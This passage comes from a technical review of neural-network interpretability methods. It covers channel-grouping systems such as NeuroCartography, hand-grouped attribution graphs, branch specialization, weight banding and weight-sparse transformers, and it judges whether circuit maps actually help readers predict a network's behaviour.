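| CKA heat map | Yes | Yes, but only as part of a total | No, a sample | Yes | One number per pair of layers |
| Class graph | Yes, the main ones | No | No, images of one class | No | A few channels per layer and their links |
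| Prompt graph | Yes | No | No, one prompt | No | Active features and their direct effects |
| Virtual-weight map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every fixed connection, mostly interference |

Only the virtual-weight map is global in all four senses, and it is much too large to read. The tiny one-layer transformer discussed earlier has about 331 million virtual weights. Looking at one per second without stopping would take more than ten years. The map also omits whatever changes with the input, such as how strongly each feature is active.

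One can shrink a map by dropping nodes, merging them, describing larger structures, or training a network with fewer connections. Dropping nodes makes the map less complete. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one invented acronym from 236 nodes to 27, its completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

### Grouping channels that respond alike

NeuroCartography, a 2021 system, merges InceptionV1 channels that are in the same layer and seem to detect the same concept. Comparing every pair of channels on 1.2 million photographs would take too long, so the system works in two stages.

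The first stage lists the 200 photographs that activate each channel most. The similarity s of two channels is the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on either. To avoid comparing all pairs, the system computes 2,000 short codes from each list and puts two channels together if at least one code matches. Each code consists of three values, and each value matches with probability s, so the probability of putting the channels together is

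1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

Two channels that share 36 photographs have a similarity of 36/364 = 0.099, and the system puts them together about 86 per cent of the time. It puts together two channels that share only 10 photographs about 3 per cent of the time.

Channels for cars and for roads could pass this stage, because cars and roads often appear in the same photographs. So the second stage compares where the channels are active, using up to 100 photographs. Suppose a car channel is active at 10 positions and a road channel at 20, with 2 in common. Their overlap is 2 out of the 28 positions where either is active, or 0.07, and the system would probably separate them. But a close match on a single photograph is enough to keep two channels together.

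The curve detectors show why position matters. The first stage grouped them, and the second separated them because units for different orientations are active in different places. Curve units with opposite orientations have opposite effects on the next layer, which a single node for "curves" would have hidden.

NeuroCartography links two groups of channels by taking the influence counts that Hohman and colleagues introduced in SUMMIT and averaging them over every pair with one channel from each group. Suppose one group has five channels and the other has four, which gives 20 pairs. If one pair is linked on 300 photographs and the other 19 never are, the average is 300/20 = 15. The map would then show a weak link between the groups, although two of their channels are strongly linked.

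*ConceptExplainer* (2022), a paper on a different visualization system, points out that NeuroCartography's concepts depend on the layer. A concept that persists through five layers would appear as five groups. NeuroCartography's second view partly makes up for this by placing channels from all layers on one plane, with channels activated by the same photographs close together. Channels for watermarks from several layers formed a cluster far from everything else. This view helps a reader find similar channels at different depths, but doesn't show whether one feeds another.

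Users can also activate a group artificially, without an input image. The system sets every value in the group's channels to 1 and computes which later groups respond. Activating "dog face" in layer mixed4c also activated a more specific "furry dog face" group in later layers. Unlike the averaged counts, this method follows an effect through many layers. But it creates a very unnatural state, in which the "dog face" feature is active at every position and no other feature inhibits the later channels.

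NeuroCartography tested its groups on 244 people. Each question showed image patches for six channels, and people marked the channels they thought belonged together. Usually five came from one group and the sixth was an intruder, but sometimes all six were unrelated. The false-positive rate was 11.8 per cent for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1 per cent for groups picked by hand. It was 30.6 per cent when all the channels were unrelated, so people often see patterns where there are none. The automatic groups were therefore fairly coherent, but the test only covered whether their channels respond to similar things. Someone reading a link between two groups would naturally assume that the channels in a group also have similar effects on later layers, which the test didn't show.

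### Grouping by hand, and what a group can hide

Even after pruning, a prompt graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, partly because the learned features are narrower than the concepts a reader has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became even narrower in larger transcoders.

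They therefore grouped features by hand. Depending on the point they wanted to illustrate, they looked for features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar links. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Some groups contain features with several meanings. For example, one feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

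Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the selected groups explain or how coherent the groups are, and left readers to judge both. They chose the groups after seeing the graph, so a tidy diagram is not good evidence for the mechanism by itself. Interventions on the groups are better evidence, though they can also fail.

Suppose a model reads "She walked to the bank", and two features are active on "bank", one for money and one for rivers. Both have an activation of 2. Their weights to a later feature that promotes "loan" are 1.5 and −1.5, so they contribute

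money: 2 × 1.5 = 3

river: 2 × (−1.5) = −3

If someone merges the two features into one node called "bank", that node's link to "loan" is 3 − 3 = 0. The diagram would show no connection, although the two features may largely determine whether the model predicts "loan".

Removing the whole group would seem to confirm this, because the input to "loan" stays the same when both features are gone. Removing only the river feature would raise that input by 3, so testing a group requires intervening on some of its members separately.

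One remedy is to keep separate totals for positive and negative contributions, much as CNNVis does for weights. The diagram would then show both 3 and −3. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes, which would rule out the "bank" group. But two features can have effects of the same sign on one target and opposite signs on another. If the money and river features both promote a feature for "end of a phrase", merging them is harmless for that link but misleading for the link to "loan". Positive and negative contributions can't cancel in NeuroCartography's links because those links, like SUMMIT's, leave out inhibition.

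### Structures larger than a circuit

Some networks have large-scale structures that a reader can describe without naming every unit. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studies layers divided into branches, which are parallel groups of channels that can't exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has two branches in its first two layers because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. Filters for black-and-white edges formed in one branch and filters for colour in the other.

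Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches. In mixed3a, all nine units that distinguish black and white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 channels. If each unit had a one-in-eight chance of being in that branch, the probability of all nine being there would be (1/8)⁹, or about 7 in a billion. In mixed3b, all 30 units related to curves are in a branch with 96 of the 480 channels. The corresponding probability would be (1/5)³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹.

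These calculations overstate the case somewhat, because they treat the units as independent and the researchers seem to have chosen the categories after looking at the layers. Still, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A more serious objection is that both branches use 5-by-5 filters, which are larger than those in the other branches and might suit certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that if filter size were the only cause, the two branches should have specialised in the same things, but one specialised in colour and the other in curves, even though the layers are adjacent and contain similar features.

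The split in AlexNet's first layer recurs when researchers retrain the network, divide the first layers of other architectures into two branches, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Voss and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that other kinds of specialisation recur. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples of specialisation in five later layers of InceptionV1, from mixed4a to mixed4e, using learned features instead of channels.

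Branches may only reveal a structure that would form anyway. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. Units differed most in whether they connected to colour or black-and-white features, and the second-largest difference seemed to be between fine and coarse patterns. This suggested that a four-branch layer would divide by both properties, and a small network that they trained with four branches did roughly that.

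InceptionV1 has nine main blocks with four branches each, so 36 labels could in principle summarise it, but many branches have no obvious label. Specialisation is usually clearest when a branch makes up a small part of its layer, and in the later layers of AlexNet it is so subtle that Voss and colleagues can't rule out noise. Labels such as "curves" would also omit the connections between units, which explain how the network detects a curve.

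Weight banding is a pattern across a whole layer. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) plotted the incoming weights of each unit in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, after reducing the input channels to three groups. Nearly all the units had horizontal stripes, meaning their weights varied with vertical position but hardly with horizontal position. AlexNet had no such stripes.

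Unlike AlexNet, these three networks average each channel over most or all positions before classifying the image, which discards information about where things are. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise remove. To test this, they retrained the three networks. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed the averaging, the stripes disappeared from InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not from VGG19.

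The first result shows that the stripes come from the images, in which vertical position presumably matters more than horizontal position. The second supports the proposed explanation, but VGG19 is an exception that Petrov and colleagues don't explain. These experiments are stronger evidence than most interpretations of weights, because they change a possible cause and retrain the network. However, the claim that the last layer keeps track of height is too general to help someone find out why the network confused two breeds of dog.

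### Training a network with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers to make the network itself easier to map. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text about equally well.

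One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the last token. The circuit's four main components have only 41 links in the whole model, so a reader might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

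A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes just one. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, but an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise this to 0.2 and make the model close two.

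Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. The predicted errors are good evidence for the account because they occur on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

The circuits are readable partly because each covers only one behaviour. The researchers chose the three tasks they analysed in detail because they seemed simple, and analysing each one took about a day of a researcher's time. For the bracket task, they also merged a few nodes that seemed redundant, which they warn can hide superposition. The six main channels of that circuit have 283 links to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. Finding such a circuit without knowing the task would be difficult.

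Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a problem. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights, trained on the narrow task of predicting steps in formal proofs, but at most 90 per cent of the weights are zero, which leaves at least about 42 million nonzero.

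Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will train a leading model this way, so they also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they edited a sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one, then translated the edit into the dense model. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a successful edit doesn't show that the two models perform the rest of the task the same way.

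### Whether the maps help their readers

No controlled study seems to have shown that people predict or repair a network's behaviour better with a cross-layer map than without one. In the user studies of NeuroCartography and of the circuits of Kwon and colleagues, participants judged whether groups or links looked sensible. CNNVis helped a researcher repair a network that had stopped learning, but nobody tested whether a simpler tool, such as a table of average activations, would have done as well. Gao and colleagues had no comparison group either, and someone who knew only that attention averages over tokens might also have guessed that long lists would cause trouble.

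Even experts can misread what a feature represents. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from examples of text, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented only sums where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the label because they had the grid of all 10,000 sums.

A useful experiment would show all participants the same pictures of units and ask them to predict what happens when one unit is switched off. One group would see the real links, another shuffled links, and a third no links. The shuffled links are important because a detailed diagram might make people more confident without making them more accurate. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the study by Colin and colleagues.

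The closest thing to such an experiment used a language model as the reader. In Anthropic's test with ten groups of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat better when it was also given each feature's later connections. The comparison was controlled but small, and it used only a few links at a time.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model describe single weights. They set a weight to zero, collected the passages where this changed the predictions most, and asked the language model for a rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on other text by restoring the weight first only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't.

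Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0002, so the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0008, so 20 per cent of the effect lies outside the rule. The rule passes because the researchers required at least 75 per cent for the first figure and at most 25 per cent for the second. They also required a rule to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing.

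| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | Weights with a passing rule, strict test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between them is fairly good evidence that sparsity makes single weights easier to describe. But about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights the researchers sampled in the best model had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Relying on a language model to interpret the weights also carries a risk. For Pythia-70M, the language model wrote rules that seemed to work for 12 per cent of the weights, but nearly all of those rules failed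 the strict test.
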